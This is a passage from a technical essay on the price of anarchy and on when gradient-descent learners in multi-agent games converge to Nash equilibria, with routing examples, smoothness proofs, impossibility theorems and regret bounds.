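| 10 | 79% | 17 minutes | 3.51 |
| 100 | 95% | 3 minutes | 18.3 |

When p = 100, diverting fewer than one car in twenty to the slow road would cut the average trip from an hour to just over three minutes. No driver wants to be diverted, since the slow road still takes an hour. For large p, the optimum sends about (ln p)/p of the cars to the slow road, and those cars account for most of the remaining travel time. The price of anarchy therefore grows in proportion to p/ln p.

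*The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002) proves that the worst ratio for large networks with many origins and destinations is no higher than the worst ratio for two parallel roads, provided the allowed delays include all constants and the other delays meet mild conditions. For polynomial delays of degree at most p with no negative coefficients, the table gives the worst ratio for any network.

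The worst-case ratio depends much more on the shape of the delay function than on the layout of the network. For a simple queue, where the delay is 1/(u − x) with traffic x and capacity u, the worst-case ratio depends on spare capacity. It is about 1.2 if the smallest link could carry twice the total traffic, and about 2.2 if it could carry only 10% more than the total.

When delays rise steeply, the worst ratio is much higher for countable agents than for negligible ones. With quadratic delays it is about 9.6, compared with 1.63 for negligible agents. With polynomial delays of degree d, the worst ratio for countable agents grows roughly like (d/ln d)ᵈ.

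### How close real traffic comes to the bounds

A worst-case bound covers every amount of traffic, but for most amounts the equilibrium is close to optimal. In Pigou's original network, one road has a fixed delay of 1 and the other has a delay of x when x units of traffic use it. If the total traffic M is at most 1/2, everyone takes the variable road in both the equilibrium and the optimum, so the ratio is 1. The ratio rises to 4/3 at M = 1. Beyond that, the total delay is M at equilibrium and M − 1/4 at the optimum, so the ratio falls, reaching 1.03 at M = 10.

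*When Is Selfish Routing Bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) proves that in any network with polynomial delays, the ratio approaches 1 as traffic becomes very light or very heavy. This isn't true of every delay function. The paper also constructs a network of three parallel links with smooth, convex delays where the ratio stays above a fixed value greater than 1 however much traffic there is.

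Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues then computed the ratio for a standard model of the roads of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, in which most delays are fourth-degree polynomials. The worst-case bound for that degree is 2.15. At the median traffic level, about 360,000 trips an hour, the actual ratio was about 1.005, and below about 37,000 trips an hour it was exactly 1. They also cite a study of commuting students in Singapore, whose upper estimate of the ratio there was between 1.11 and 1.22.

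These figures assume that drivers are in equilibrium. Within that assumption, the bounds are safe but very loose for ordinary road networks.

### The same learners, a different ratio

If we add to agent i's loss a term that depends only on the other agents' strategies, the term's gradient with respect to xᵢ is zero, so agent i takes the same steps as before. The equilibria don't change either, but the price of anarchy can change a great deal.

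The prisoner's dilemma shows this. Each suspect's loss is 2 − xᵢ + 3xⱼ, where xᵢ is their own probability of confessing and xⱼ is the other suspect's. In every row below, the gradient of each suspect's loss with respect to their own probability is −1, so gradient descent takes the same path to mutual confession.

| Change to each suspect's loss | Total if both confess | Lowest total | Ratio | Difference |
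|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 2.00 | 4 |
| Add 10 years | 28 | 24 | 1.17 | 4 |
| Subtract 0.9 years | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.82 | 4 |
| Replace 3xⱼ with 300xⱼ | 602 | 4 | 150.5 | 598 |
| Remove 3xⱼ | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last two changes alter how much harm a confession does. A measure of inefficiency ought to respond to that harm even though the learners ignore it, because ignoring it causes the inefficiency. But adding or subtracting a constant moves the ratio from 1.17 to 2.82, although it doesn't change how agents affect one another and confession still wastes four years in total.

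Constants also affect which games the standard bounds cover. Both proofs for affine delays require the constant term b to be non-negative, so they exclude games where an empty resource would have a negative delay. In a game with discrete agents, nobody ever experiences that delay, because any resource in use has a load of at least 1.

Piliouras and colleagues give the example of a shared machine that needs a second to reset between jobs. The first job takes one second and each later one takes two, so k jobs take 2k − 1 seconds. This delay is positive for every possible load and rises with load, but the 5/2 bound doesn't apply because the intercept is −1. A line fitted to measured delays can also have a negative intercept. Higher-degree polynomials are more likely to fall outside the standard bounds, which require every coefficient to be non-negative.

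Without the restriction on b, there is no bound at all. Piliouras and colleagues prove this with two agents who each have two strategies. In their first game, both agents always have the same loss:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | w + 1 | w |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 1 | w + 1 |

Here w can be any number above 1. This becomes a congestion game if each cell holds one resource. Agent 1 takes both resources in a row and agent 2 takes both in a column, so they share exactly one. A resource has a small delay δ when used alone, and the shared one has a delay equal to the number in its cell minus δ. If δ is below 1/2, every delay is positive and rises with load. Because there are only two possible loads, a straight line fits each resource's delay exactly.

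Both agents would prefer the lower left, where each has a loss of 1. But the upper right is also an equilibrium, because an agent that moves alone raises its loss from w to w + 1. The price of anarchy is therefore w, which can be arbitrarily large.

That construction uses steep delays, but their second game shows that the ratio can be large even when the slopes are tiny. It is the same two-link game, except that each link has a delay of ε² when one agent uses it and ε when both do, with ε below 1/2. If both agents choose a link by tossing a coin, their expected total delay is ε + ε², while the optimum is 2ε². The ratio is therefore (1 + ε)/(2ε). When ε = 0.01, the ratio is 50.5 and the slope is less than 0.01.

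Piliouras and colleagues conclude that the classical bounds depend more on how the costs are written down than on anything strategic. That is right about the learners, but it understates the importance of the restriction on b. A non-negative intercept guarantees that when k users share a resource, each user's cost is at most k times that of a lone user. In the second game with ε = 0.01, a second user makes the link a hundred times as costly. If zero cost has a fixed meaning, that increase is a severe externality, and a large ratio describes it reasonably.

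A negative intercept doesn't always make the ratio unbounded either. If every resource has a delay proportional to 2k − 1, as the shared machine does, the smoothness argument still works with different numbers. All non-negative integers satisfy

y(2z + 1) ≤ (13/5) y(2y − 1) + (2/5) z(2z − 1)

which gives a bound of 13/3, or about 4.3. The ratio becomes unbounded only when one allows delays that jump by arbitrarily large factors. So someone who has measured the delays can often still get a guarantee, but it may be weaker than 5/2.

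### Near-optimal outcomes that are worse than playing safe

The price of anarchy compares an outcome with the best the agents could achieve together. Piliouras and colleagues instead compare the outcome with each agent's safety level, which is the lowest expected loss the agent can guarantee even if all the others coordinate against it.

Suppose ten agents choose between two identical links, and the delay on a link equals its load. At the optimum, five agents use each link and the total delay is 50. An agent that picks a link by coin toss shares it with an average of 4.5 of the other nine, whatever they do, so its safety level, the expected delay it can guarantee itself, is 5.5. If all ten agents use the same link, each has a delay of 10, almost twice its safety level, and the total is 100. The price-of-anarchy bound for affine delays is 5/2, so any total up to 125 counts as approximately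 optimal, including this one.

With N agents, each agent's shortfall is (N − 1)/2, which grows with N, while the ratio to the optimum stays at 2. Steeper delays make the outcome worse. If the delay is the square of the load, each of the ten agents has a delay of 100 when it could have guaranteed itself 50.5. The total delay is four times the optimum, well below the upper bound of 9.6 for quadratic delays.

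The example shows that a social cost within a factor of 5/2 of the optimum doesn't by itself mean that the agents are doing tolerably well. It doesn't predict that learners will end up crowded onto one link. That outcome isn't an equilibrium, or even a coarse correlated equilibrium, because any agent would gain by moving. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no fixed strategy would lower an agent's expected loss, so no random mixture of fixed strategies would either, including the agent's safety strategy. Agents at any of the equilibria the bound was proved for therefore do at least as well as their safety levels.

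An equilibrium can leave agents no better off than playing safe would. When all agents choose at random among identical links, each one's expected loss equals the loss it could guarantee against opponents who were trying to hurt it but had to randomise independently. Piliouras and colleagues prove this for any number of agents and links when the delay is a power of the load. In the game with two agents and two links, each agent's expected loss is 1.5, even though both would do better on different links.

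The safety level can mislead in the other direction. Suppose 100 agents choose between two links, and the delay on each link equals its load. If the agents choose at random, each has an expected delay of 50.5. This is again the safety level, so by that standard they gain nothing from their common interest in spreading out. But an even split would reduce each agent's delay only to 50, so the ratio of 1.01 is more informative.

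### When zero has a meaning

A natural defence of the ratio is that many costs are measured in real units with a meaningful zero. Travel time is one example, so we can't arbitrarily subtract an hour from every journey to make a road network's ratio look worse. In the Braess network from the previous section, drivers took 80 minutes instead of 65, and it makes sense to call that 23% longer. Piliouras and colleagues accept that the ratio works under this premise, but they consider the premise strict.

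Even with real units, the ratio depends on what is included. If each of those drivers also spends half an hour walking to and from the car, the comparison is 110 minutes against 95, or 16% longer. The percentages with and without the walk are both correct, and the loss is 15 minutes either way.

Auctions also have a natural zero. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2017) measures welfare in money, as the amount the winner would have been willing to pay. It shows that when one item goes to the highest bidder, who pays their own bid, every equilibrium achieves at least 63% of the maximum expected welfare.

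A simpler version of their argument gives 50% and has the same structure as the smoothness proof. Let v be the highest value anyone places on the item and p the price it sells for. Suppose the bidder with value v bid v/2 instead. They would either win and gain v/2, or lose because someone had already bid at least v/2. Either way, they would gain at least v/2 − p. In equilibrium they gain at least that much, and no other bidder has a negative gain. Adding the seller's revenue p gives a total welfare of at least v/2.

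The defence is weaker for artificial agents whose designers made up the reward. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, each agent's reward per round was −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, so agents lose twice as much when both defect. If the designers had added 10 to every reward, the agents would have learned in the same way, but the rewards would have been 9 and 8, giving a ratio of 9/8 instead of 2, with no reason to prefer either ratio as the measure of the game's inefficiency.

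For such agents, the difference between the social cost reached and the optimal one is a safer measure, because an added constant cancels. The smoothness proof adapts to it with little change. Suppose that for some μ below 1 and some constant D, every x and x* satisfy

Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ) ≤ (1 − μ) C(x*) + μ C(x) + D

The same three lines then show that the total loss at any equilibrium exceeds the optimum by at most D/(1 − μ). Adding a constant to every loss raises both sides equally, so D and μ don't change. In the prisoner's dilemma, the condition holds with μ = 0 and D = 6, which bounds the gap at 6 years, while the actual gap is 4. But the gap depends on the unit of measurement and usually grows with the number of agents, so judging whether it is large requires comparing it with a second difference, such as how far the optimum lies below the agents' combined safety levels. In the prisoner's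 dilemma, each suspect can guarantee at most 4 years by confessing, so the combined safety level is 8 years, which is 4 above the optimum. Mutual confession also totals 8 years, so the suspects lose all of that possible improvement.

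## When gradient descent converges to a Nash equilibrium

A price-of-anarchy bound in its basic form is about agents at a Nash equilibrium, so applying it to gradient learners requires showing that they get there. "Learning converges" can mean any of four things:

- The last iterate converges, meaning that the agents' strategies settle down.
- The time average converges. The strategies may keep moving, but their average over the run settles.
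- The limit is a Nash equilibrium.
- The limit is an equilibrium that the bound covers.

The bound applies to the learners' final outcome only if their strategies converge to an equilibrium it covers. Convergence of the time average is not enough, as a small example shows.

### Two games that differ by one sign

Two agents choose any real numbers x and y, and their losses are

f₁ = x²/2 + bxy and f₂ = y²/2 − bxy

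The constant b measures how strongly the agents affect each other. The xy terms in their costs have opposite signs, so they cancel in the social cost. This leaves (x² + y²)/2, half the squared distance from the origin. The origin is both the social optimum and the only Nash equilibrium.

The agents' own gradients are x + by and y − bx, so one step of simultaneous gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − η)x − ηby and y ← (1 − η)y + ηbx

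Each gradient step rotates the point (x, y) around the origin and multiplies its squared distance from the origin by (1 − η)² + η²b². The agents approach the equilibrium only if that factor is below 1, which requires η < 2/(1 + b²). The upper limit on the step size is therefore 2 without interaction (b = 0) and 0.2 when b = 3.

| Step size η, with b = 3 | Squared distance multiplied by | Distance after 20 steps, starting from 1 |
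|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.925 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 13.8 |

At η = 0.2, the agents circle the origin forever. Their average strategy converges to the origin, where the social cost is 0, but they incur a cost of 0.5 at every step. Computing the cost of their average strategy would therefore make the run look optimal. The agents also have high regret, because each would have done better by playing 0 throughout.

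This problem does not appear in continuous time, where the distance shrinks like e⁻ᵗ for every b. Adding agents, like increasing b, can make a step size too large, as a later section shows. If the losses lack the terms x²/2 and y²/2, the factor becomes 1 + η²b², and no step size is small enough.

Changing the sign in agent 2's loss gives f₂ = y²/2 + bxy. The origin is still a Nash equilibrium, because when one agent plays 0, the other's loss is half the square of its own number. But each step now multiplies x + y by 1 − η(1 + b) and x − y by 1 + η(b − 1). If b is above 1, x − y grows, and if b is below −1, x + y grows instead. With b = 3 and η = 0.1, only agents that start with x = y converge to the origin. Agents that start at x = 1 and y = 0.98 come within 0.07 of it after seven steps and then move away for good.

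The agents benefit from leaving this equilibrium. If x and y must both lie between −1 and 1, the agents end at x = 1 and y = −1, which is also a Nash equilibrium. The total loss there is −5, the lowest possible, compared with 0 at the origin.

### Conditions that guarantee convergence

Each agent's loss has the same curvature in its own strategy in both games, so checking the agents one at a time cannot tell the games apart. What matters is how all their gradients change together. Let g(x) be the list of the agents' own gradients at the joint strategy x. A game is strictly monotone if

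⟨g(x′) − g(x), x′ − x⟩ > 0 for every two different joint strategies x and x′

With a single agent, the condition is strict convexity. In the game with opposed interests, the left side equals the squared distance between x and x′ for every b, so the condition always holds. In the game with the same sign in both losses, it holds only if b is between −1 and 1.

Rosen (1965) introduced the condition as "diagonal strict concavity" in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Rosen proved that a game that satisfies it has exactly one equilibrium, and that agents whose strategies follow a certain system of differential equations converge to that equilibrium from any starting point.

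*Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* (Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2016) extends the result to learners that take discrete steps and see only noisy estimates of their gradients. Each learner adds its gradient steps to a running total and plays the allowed strategy closest to that total. If the nth step size shrinks faster than 1/√n but no faster than 1/n, the last iterate converges to the equilibrium with probability 1.

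Many practical learners keep η constant, and how small it must be depends on the game. Suppose the left side of the condition is always at least m times the squared distance between x and x′, and the gradients change by at most L times the change in strategies. Expanding the square shows that one step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by at most 1 − 2ηm + η²L², so learning converges if η < 2m/L². In the game with opposed interests, m = 1 and L² = 1 + b², which gives the limit found above. Projecting onto the allowed set preserves this bound because it never moves a point further from the equilibrium.

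Mertikopoulos and Zhou also use a weaker condition, variational stability, which compares each point only with the equilibrium x*:

⟨g(x), x − x*⟩ > 0 for every x other than x*

This condition means that the agents' combined step is always less than 90 degrees from the direction of the equilibrium. If it holds everywhere, learners with exact gradients and suitably shrinking steps converge from any starting point. If it holds only near x*, they converge from nearby, provided that their steps are small enough. The condition can hold even when the monotonicity condition fails. For example, a single agent's loss of √(1 + x) for x between 0 and 1 isn't convex, so the monotonicity condition fails, but the loss slopes down towards x = 0 from every other point.

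One of their economic examples is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls linearly with output. The game is strictly monotone if every firm's output affects the price equally. With two firms, it is still strictly monotone unless one firm's output affects the price at least about 14 times as strongly as the other's.

None of these conditions limits how inefficient the equilibrium can be. The effort game from the second section is strictly monotone, because each agent's gradient is twice its own effort. Its learners converge, but to an equilibrium whose cost relative to the optimum has no upper limit.

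A still weaker assumption is that each agent's loss is convex in its own strategy. Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove that any point their learners converge to is then a Nash equilibrium. If an agent could still lower its loss there by changing its own strategy, its gradient would keep pointing in roughly the same direction, and the accumulated steps would eventually move the agent away.

But convexity in each agent's own strategy doesn't make learners settle. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, point out that the Lorenz equations, a classic example of chaos, describe gradient learning in a game with three agents. One set of losses that produces them is

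f₁ = 5x² − 10xy, f₂ = y²/2 − 28xy + xyz and f₃ = (4/3)z² − xyz

where the agents choose x, y and z respectively. Each loss is a simple bowl in the agent's own strategy. The game has three Nash equilibria, but all of them are unstable, and from almost any starting point the strategies wander forever without repeating.

### Potential games

A potential rules out this kind of wandering, because gradient flow always lowers it. If the potential is convex, Mertikopoulos and Zhou's learners converge to the set of equilibria. But in a game with finitely many actions, the expected potential is usually not convex in the agents' action probabilities.

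*Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* (Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) proves that in almost all of these games, continuous-time gradient descent still converges to a single Nash equilibrium if every action starts with a positive probability. The proof first shows that only finitely many points could be limits, so a path along which the potential keeps falling must converge to one of them. It then rules out limits where some agent ignores a better action, because the probability of that action would be rising near such a point. The theorem is about continuous time, so it does not establish how small a real learner's steps must be.

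"Almost all" excludes degenerate games, such as those where an agent at equilibrium gives zero probability to an action just as good as the one it plays. The three-agent congestion game from the previous section is degenerate because of the indifference at its wasteful equilibrium.

That game is simple enough to solve directly. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the agents choose efficiently. The potential is 12 if none or one of them does, 10 if two do and 6 if all three do, so its expected value is

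Φ = 12 − 2(p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃)

Agent 1's slope is −2(p₂ + p₃), which is negative unless both other agents are certain to choose wastefully. All three probabilities therefore rise from any starting point where they are positive. If each agent starts with a 1% chance of choosing efficiently and η = 0.1, each step multiplies the probabilities by 1.4, and after 14 steps all three agents choose efficiently with certainty. The total cost is then 6, the optimum, although the price of anarchy is 5/2. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the wasteful equilibrium is a global maximum of the potential, where one would least expect gradient descent to end.

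They also give a short argument that covers nearly all equilibria with randomised strategies. An agent's expected loss is linear in its own probabilities, so the potential has no curvature in any single agent's strategy. The potential's matrix of second derivatives therefore has zeros on the diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Unless they are all zero, at least one is negative, and the potential falls along the corresponding eigenvector. The coin-toss equilibrium in the two-link game, for example, has eigenvalues of 2 and −2. So in most finite potential games gradient learners reach a Nash equilibrium, and any price-of-anarchy bound for the game applies to them. A later section covers which equilibrium they reach.

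### Equilibria that learners avoid, and limits that are not equilibria

Mazumdar and colleagues studied both problems in general games with smooth losses. They call an equilibrium a strict saddle if learning approaches it from some directions and moves away from it in others, like the origin in the game with the same sign in both losses. They prove that if the step sizes are small enough, the starting points from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle have zero volume, so agents that start at random avoid strict saddles with probability 1. The result also holds for noisy gradients, under standard assumptions about the noise.

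To see how common such equilibria are, they generated random games in which two agents control the same linear system and each tries to minimize its own quadratic cost. For each setting of the cost parameters, they drew 1,000 systems, computed a Nash equilibrium and checked its stability. Depending on the parameters, the equilibrium was a strict saddle in up to about 25% of the games. The systems had only two state variables, and policy gradient does find the optimum in the corresponding one-agent problem.

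Gradient learners can also settle at a point that is not an equilibrium at all. Here is a case from a family that Mazumdar and colleagues describe:

f₁ = x² + 2xy and f₂ = −y²/2 − 2xy

If agent 1 plays 0, agent 2's loss is −y²/2, so any y other than 0 would be better for agent 2. But with η = 0.1, the agents spiral into the origin. Suppose y rises slightly above 0. Agent 1's loss is now lowest at x = −y, so x moves towards −y. Once x gets there, the slope of agent 2's loss is −y − 2x = y, which is positive, so gradient descent pushes y back down. Agent 2 never gets the benefit of moving away from 0 because agent 1 responds to the move.

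If both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which agent 1 plays 0 and agent 2 plays −1 or 1 with equal probability. The total loss there is −1/2, which is the social optimum. Gradient learners that start near the origin instead end with a total loss of 0, so even a tight bound on the inefficiency of equilibria does not apply to them.

In a potential game, every stable limit is at least a local equilibrium, but learners avoid some equilibria. In a two-agent zero-sum game, where one agent's loss is the other's gain, learners are attracted to every equilibrium at which each agent's loss curves upwards in its own strategy, but they may also be attracted to points that are not equilibria. General games can have both problems.

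### Why a better learning rule does not settle the matter

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled rule guarantees convergence to Nash equilibrium, even when the equilibrium is unique. A rule is uncoupled if each agent's movement depends only on the current joint strategy and its own loss function, not on the other agents' loss functions. Gradient descent is uncoupled, and so are most other natural rules. The difficulty therefore lies in what the agents know, and a cleverer rule that uses the same information would not remove it.

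One of their proofs uses a game with three agents and two actions. Agent 1 wants to choose a different action from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin. A slight change to agent 3's payoffs can move the equilibrium so that agent 1 plays its first action with probability 0.51 while the others still toss fair coins. A rule that converges in the new game must leave agent 1 at rest at the new equilibrium. Agent 1's loss function has not changed, so an uncoupled rule must also leave agent 1 at rest at the same point of the original game.

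The same argument works for any probability near 1/2. So near the original equilibrium, the speed at which an agent changes its strategy does not depend on that strategy, and nothing pulls the agent back when it strays. The matrix that describes the motion has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Hart and Mas-Colell consider smooth rules that would pull agents strictly toward the equilibrium from every direction, which would require every eigenvalue to have a negative real part. That is impossible when the eigenvalues sum to zero. For gradient descent, they are −2 and 1 ± 1.73i, so agents near the equilibrium spiral away from it unless all three have the same probability.

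The theorem does not apply to some special classes of games. Hart and Mas-Colell list two-person zero-sum games and two-person potential games among those where some uncoupled rule does reach a Nash equilibrium. In such games, an agent can infer something about the others' loss functions from its own. They also note that uncoupled rules can reach *correlated* equilibria, a wider class in which the agents' choices may be statistically dependent.

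Convergence can fail even when agents have full information about one another. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-agent game with three actions each in which no deterministic learning rule converges to equilibrium from every starting point, whether or not each agent's updates depend on the other's payoffs. The proof is topological. The game's equilibria form a closed loop, which has a hole in the middle, but the space of all joint strategies has no hole. If every path led steadily into the loop, either both would have a hole or neither would.

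This theorem applies only if every equilibrium is a resting point and a single quantity decreases along all paths and takes the same value at every equilibrium on the loop. The game is also degenerate, since a typical game has isolated equilibria instead of a loop. Milionis and colleagues prove that every non-degenerate game has a rule that converges, which is to compute an equilibrium beforehand and move straight toward it. They also extend the impossibility result to approximate equilibria in a family of games that includes non-degenerate ones, but only by assuming that every approximate equilibrium is also a resting point.

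A rule that heads straight for a known equilibrium is hardly learning, because the difficulty lies in finding the equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, prove that taking even one step of this rule is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient algorithm is known. They conjecture that no rule with efficiently computable steps converges to equilibrium in every game, unless equilibria themselves can be computed efficiently. The conjecture is open, and they show why the usual kind of proof is unlikely to settle it. A rule could take easy steps but need exponentially many of them, so the hardness of finding an equilibrium does not directly rule out such a rule.

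### Neural networks and local equilibria

Most of the results above that prove convergence to a true Nash equilibrium assume that each agent's loss is convex in its own strategy. Losses that are linear in an agent's own probabilities meet this condition, but the losses of neural networks do not, so when networks converge, we can expect a local Nash equilibrium at best.

The smoothness proof requires more than a local equilibrium, which rules out gains only from small changes in strategy. An agent's part of the social optimum may be far from its current strategy, so switching to it might help the agent a great deal.

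The resulting inefficiency can be large even if the agents do not affect one another. Suppose each agent's loss depends only on its own strategy and has two local minima, with losses of 100 and 1. At any Nash equilibrium every agent has a loss of 1, so the price of anarchy is 1. But gradient learners that start in the basin of the worse minimum stay there, and their loss is 100 times the optimum. This inefficiency comes from ordinary local minima, which bounds on strategic inefficiency are not designed to measure. A network also limits which strategies an agent can express. If its weights cannot represent the agent's part of the optimum, even a true Nash equilibrium in the space of weights may not be one in the original game.

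With several agents, there may not even be a local equilibrium to find. When a single loss rises to infinity in every direction, gradient descent with a small enough step settles at a point where the gradient is zero, under mild conditions. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, constructed two losses with the same property for which this fails. Near the origin, they are approximately

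f₁ ≈ −x²/2 + xy and f₂ ≈ −y²/2 − xy

This is the game with opposed interests and b = 1, but with the sign of each agent's own curvature flipped. Gradient learners spiral outwards near the origin, and terms in x⁶ and y⁶ push them back in when they are far from it. The origin is the only point where both gradients are zero, and it is a local maximum of each agent's loss in its own strategy. An algorithm that avoids such maxima and stops only where both gradients are zero must therefore keep moving forever or diverge to infinite losses.

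Adding a local equilibrium to a game does not necessarily make gradient learners likely to reach it. Letcher altered the losses only inside a tiny disc around the origin, which made the origin a proper local minimum for both agents. Learners that start outside the disc still follow the original dynamics and may never enter it. Shrinking the disc can make the chance of reaching the equilibrium arbitrarily small.

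Letcher left open whether cycles like these occur in large networks trained on practical problems. But no general theorem about smooth losses could exclude them, because simultaneous gradient descent can produce any continuous motion. It produces the desired velocities if each agent's loss is minus the integral of that agent's velocity with respect to its own strategy.

The table below lists what each assumption delivers. A price-of-anarchy bound for the particular game is always a separate requirement.

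| Assumption | What converges | Which bound applies |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly monotone game | The last iterate, to the only Nash equilibrium, if steps are small enough or shrink suitably | Any bound on Nash equilibria |
| Losses convex in each agent's own strategy, and variational stability near one equilibrium | The last iterate, from nearby starting points with small enough steps that shrink suitably | Any bound on Nash equilibria |
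| Non-degenerate potential game with finitely many actions | The continuous-time path, to one of finitely many Nash equilibria | Any bound on Nash equilibria that includes randomised ones |
| Losses convex in each agent's own strategy, and nothing more | Possibly nothing, but any limit is a Nash equilibrium | A bound on Nash equilibria if the strategies settle, and otherwise only one that holds for low-regret play |
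| Only the time average of the strategies settles | The average strategy, while actual play may keep moving | None from this fact alone |
| Non-convex losses with a potential | If the strategies settle, almost always a local Nash equilibrium | None that assumes a full Nash equilibrium |
| Non-convex losses in general | Possibly nothing, or a point that is not even a local equilibrium | None that assumes a Nash equilibrium |

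## Low regret in place of convergence

Gradient learners may cycle or wander without converging, but a cost bound can still apply. The smoothness proof uses equilibrium only once, to establish that no agent would gain by switching alone to its part of the social optimum. Over many rounds, the proof needs only that no agent would have gained much in total by using that strategy in every round.

### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

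Suppose the agents play T rounds, and x(t) is the joint strategy in round t. Agent i's regret is

Rᵢ(T) = Σₜ fᵢ(x(t)) − min_z Σₜ fᵢ(z, x₋ᵢ(t))

where z is a single strategy used in every round. The comparison leaves the other agents' play as it was and ignores how they might have reacted to z. An agent has low regret if Rᵢ(T)/T tends to zero, or stays below it, as T grows.

In the two-link game from the first section, suppose both agents use the first link in odd rounds and the second in even rounds. Each then has a delay of 2 in every round. Staying on one link would have given an average delay of 1.5, because the other agent is there half the time, so each agent's regret over T rounds is 0.5T. If the agents instead swap links every round but always use different ones, each has a delay of 1 and a regret of −0.5T, so they have no regret even though their strategies never converge.

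Any history of play over T rounds defines a distribution over joint strategies, obtained by picking a round uniformly at random and taking the strategies the agents played in it. Agent i's expected loss under this distribution is its average loss over the T rounds, and committing to one fixed strategy could lower that loss by at most Rᵢ(T)/T. So if every agent's regret per round is at most ε, the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the distribution approaches the set of exact coarse correlated equilibria.

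Unlike the agents' separate averages, this distribution records which strategies they played together. The agents that swap links each use the first link half the time, just like agents that toss coins. But they never collide, so their total delay is 2 instead of 3.

### Why gradient descent has low regret

From one agent's point of view, the other agents' learning only means that its loss function changes from round to round. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, studied projected gradient descent on such a changing sequence and applied the result to repeated games. The bound needs four assumptions:

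- The agent's loss is convex in its own strategy, whatever the others do.
- The gradient of that loss never exceeds some length G.
- No two strategies in its strategy set are more than D apart.
- The step size suits the length of the run, or shrinks at a suitable rate.

Let g(t) be the agent's own gradient in round t, and let z be any fixed strategy. Projection never moves a point further from z, so

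‖xᵢ(t+1) − z‖² ≤ ‖xᵢ(t) − z‖² − 2η⟨g(t), xᵢ(t) − z⟩ + η²G²

By convexity, the inner product is at least the loss the agent would have saved in that round by playing z. A round in which z would have been much better therefore moves the agent closer to z, apart from the small term η²G². The distance to z starts at no more than D and cannot fall below zero, so such rounds cannot continue indefinitely. Adding up the inequality over all rounds gives

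Rᵢ(T) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

With η = D/(G√T), the right side is DG√T. If the agent doesn't know T in advance, it can use D/(G√t) in round t, which makes the bound at most 1.5 times as large. Either way, the bound on regret per round shrinks like 1/√T. If η stays fixed as the run gets longer, the bound on regret per round never falls below ηG²/2. A later section shows how much damage a fixed η can do.

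An agent can achieve low regret however the other agents behave and whatever their losses are. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) extended the approach to learners that observe only the loss of the strategy they played, without its gradient. The approach assumes that the agent's own loss is convex, which is restrictive because the losses of neural networks generally are not.

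### The smoothness proof with regret

Write R for the sum of all the agents' regrets, and take a (λ, μ)-smooth game with social optimum x*.

1. Σₜ C(x(t)) = Σᵢ Σₜ fᵢ(x(t)), by the definition of social cost.
2. This is at most Σᵢ Σₜ fᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ(t)) + R, because agent i's best fixed strategy is at least as good for it as xᵢ*.
3. Smoothness in each round bounds that by λT C(x*) + μ Σₜ C(x(t)) + R.

Rearranging and dividing by T gives

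average cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(x*) + R/((1 − μ)T)

The first term is the bound for Nash equilibria, and the second vanishes if every agent has low regret. For affine congestion games, where λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, the average cost is at most 2.5 C(x*) + 1.5R/T.

In the three-agent congestion game from earlier sections, the optimum has a cost of 6 and the wasteful equilibrium has a cost of 15. Each agent's strategy is one probability, so D = 1, and the slope of its loss is at most 4. Each regret is therefore at most 4√T, and the average cost is at most 15 + 18/√T. No outcome in this game has a cost above 16, so this bound is informative only after 324 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the bound is 15.18.

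Actual gradient learners do much better here. With the step size that the bound gives for 10,000 rounds, 0.0025, and a 1% initial chance of choosing efficiently, they reach the optimum in about 460 rounds. Their average cost over the whole run is about 6.4.

In *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (2008), Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues proposed replacing equilibrium with low regret. They defined the price of total anarchy as the worst ratio of average cost to optimal cost when every agent has vanishing regret. An agent at a Nash equilibrium has zero regret, so this ratio is never below the price of anarchy. They proved that the two are equal in several classes of games, including congestion games with linear delays. Roughgarden later showed that any smoothness proof also covers low-regret play, so each class doesn't need a separate proof.

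In some games, the guarantee holds even if some agents don't try to minimise regret. Blum and colleagues proved that in valid games, a class that includes market sharing and some auctions, low-regret agents achieve at least half the optimal welfare however many agents with arbitrary behaviour join them. They also describe a valid game in which agents that take turns making best responses each get an average payoff that tends to zero as their number grows, although each could have guaranteed itself a payoff of 1 every round. Low-regret agents would avoid this outcome, because they would have high regret for not playing the safe strategy.

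### What a bound on the average leaves open

The bound does not limit the cost of any particular round, including the last. In the two-link game, suppose the agents use different links in three rounds out of four and collide in the fourth. Each agent's average delay is 1.25, below the 1.5 it would expect from staying on one link. Neither therefore has any regret, even though every fourth round has the highest possible cost.

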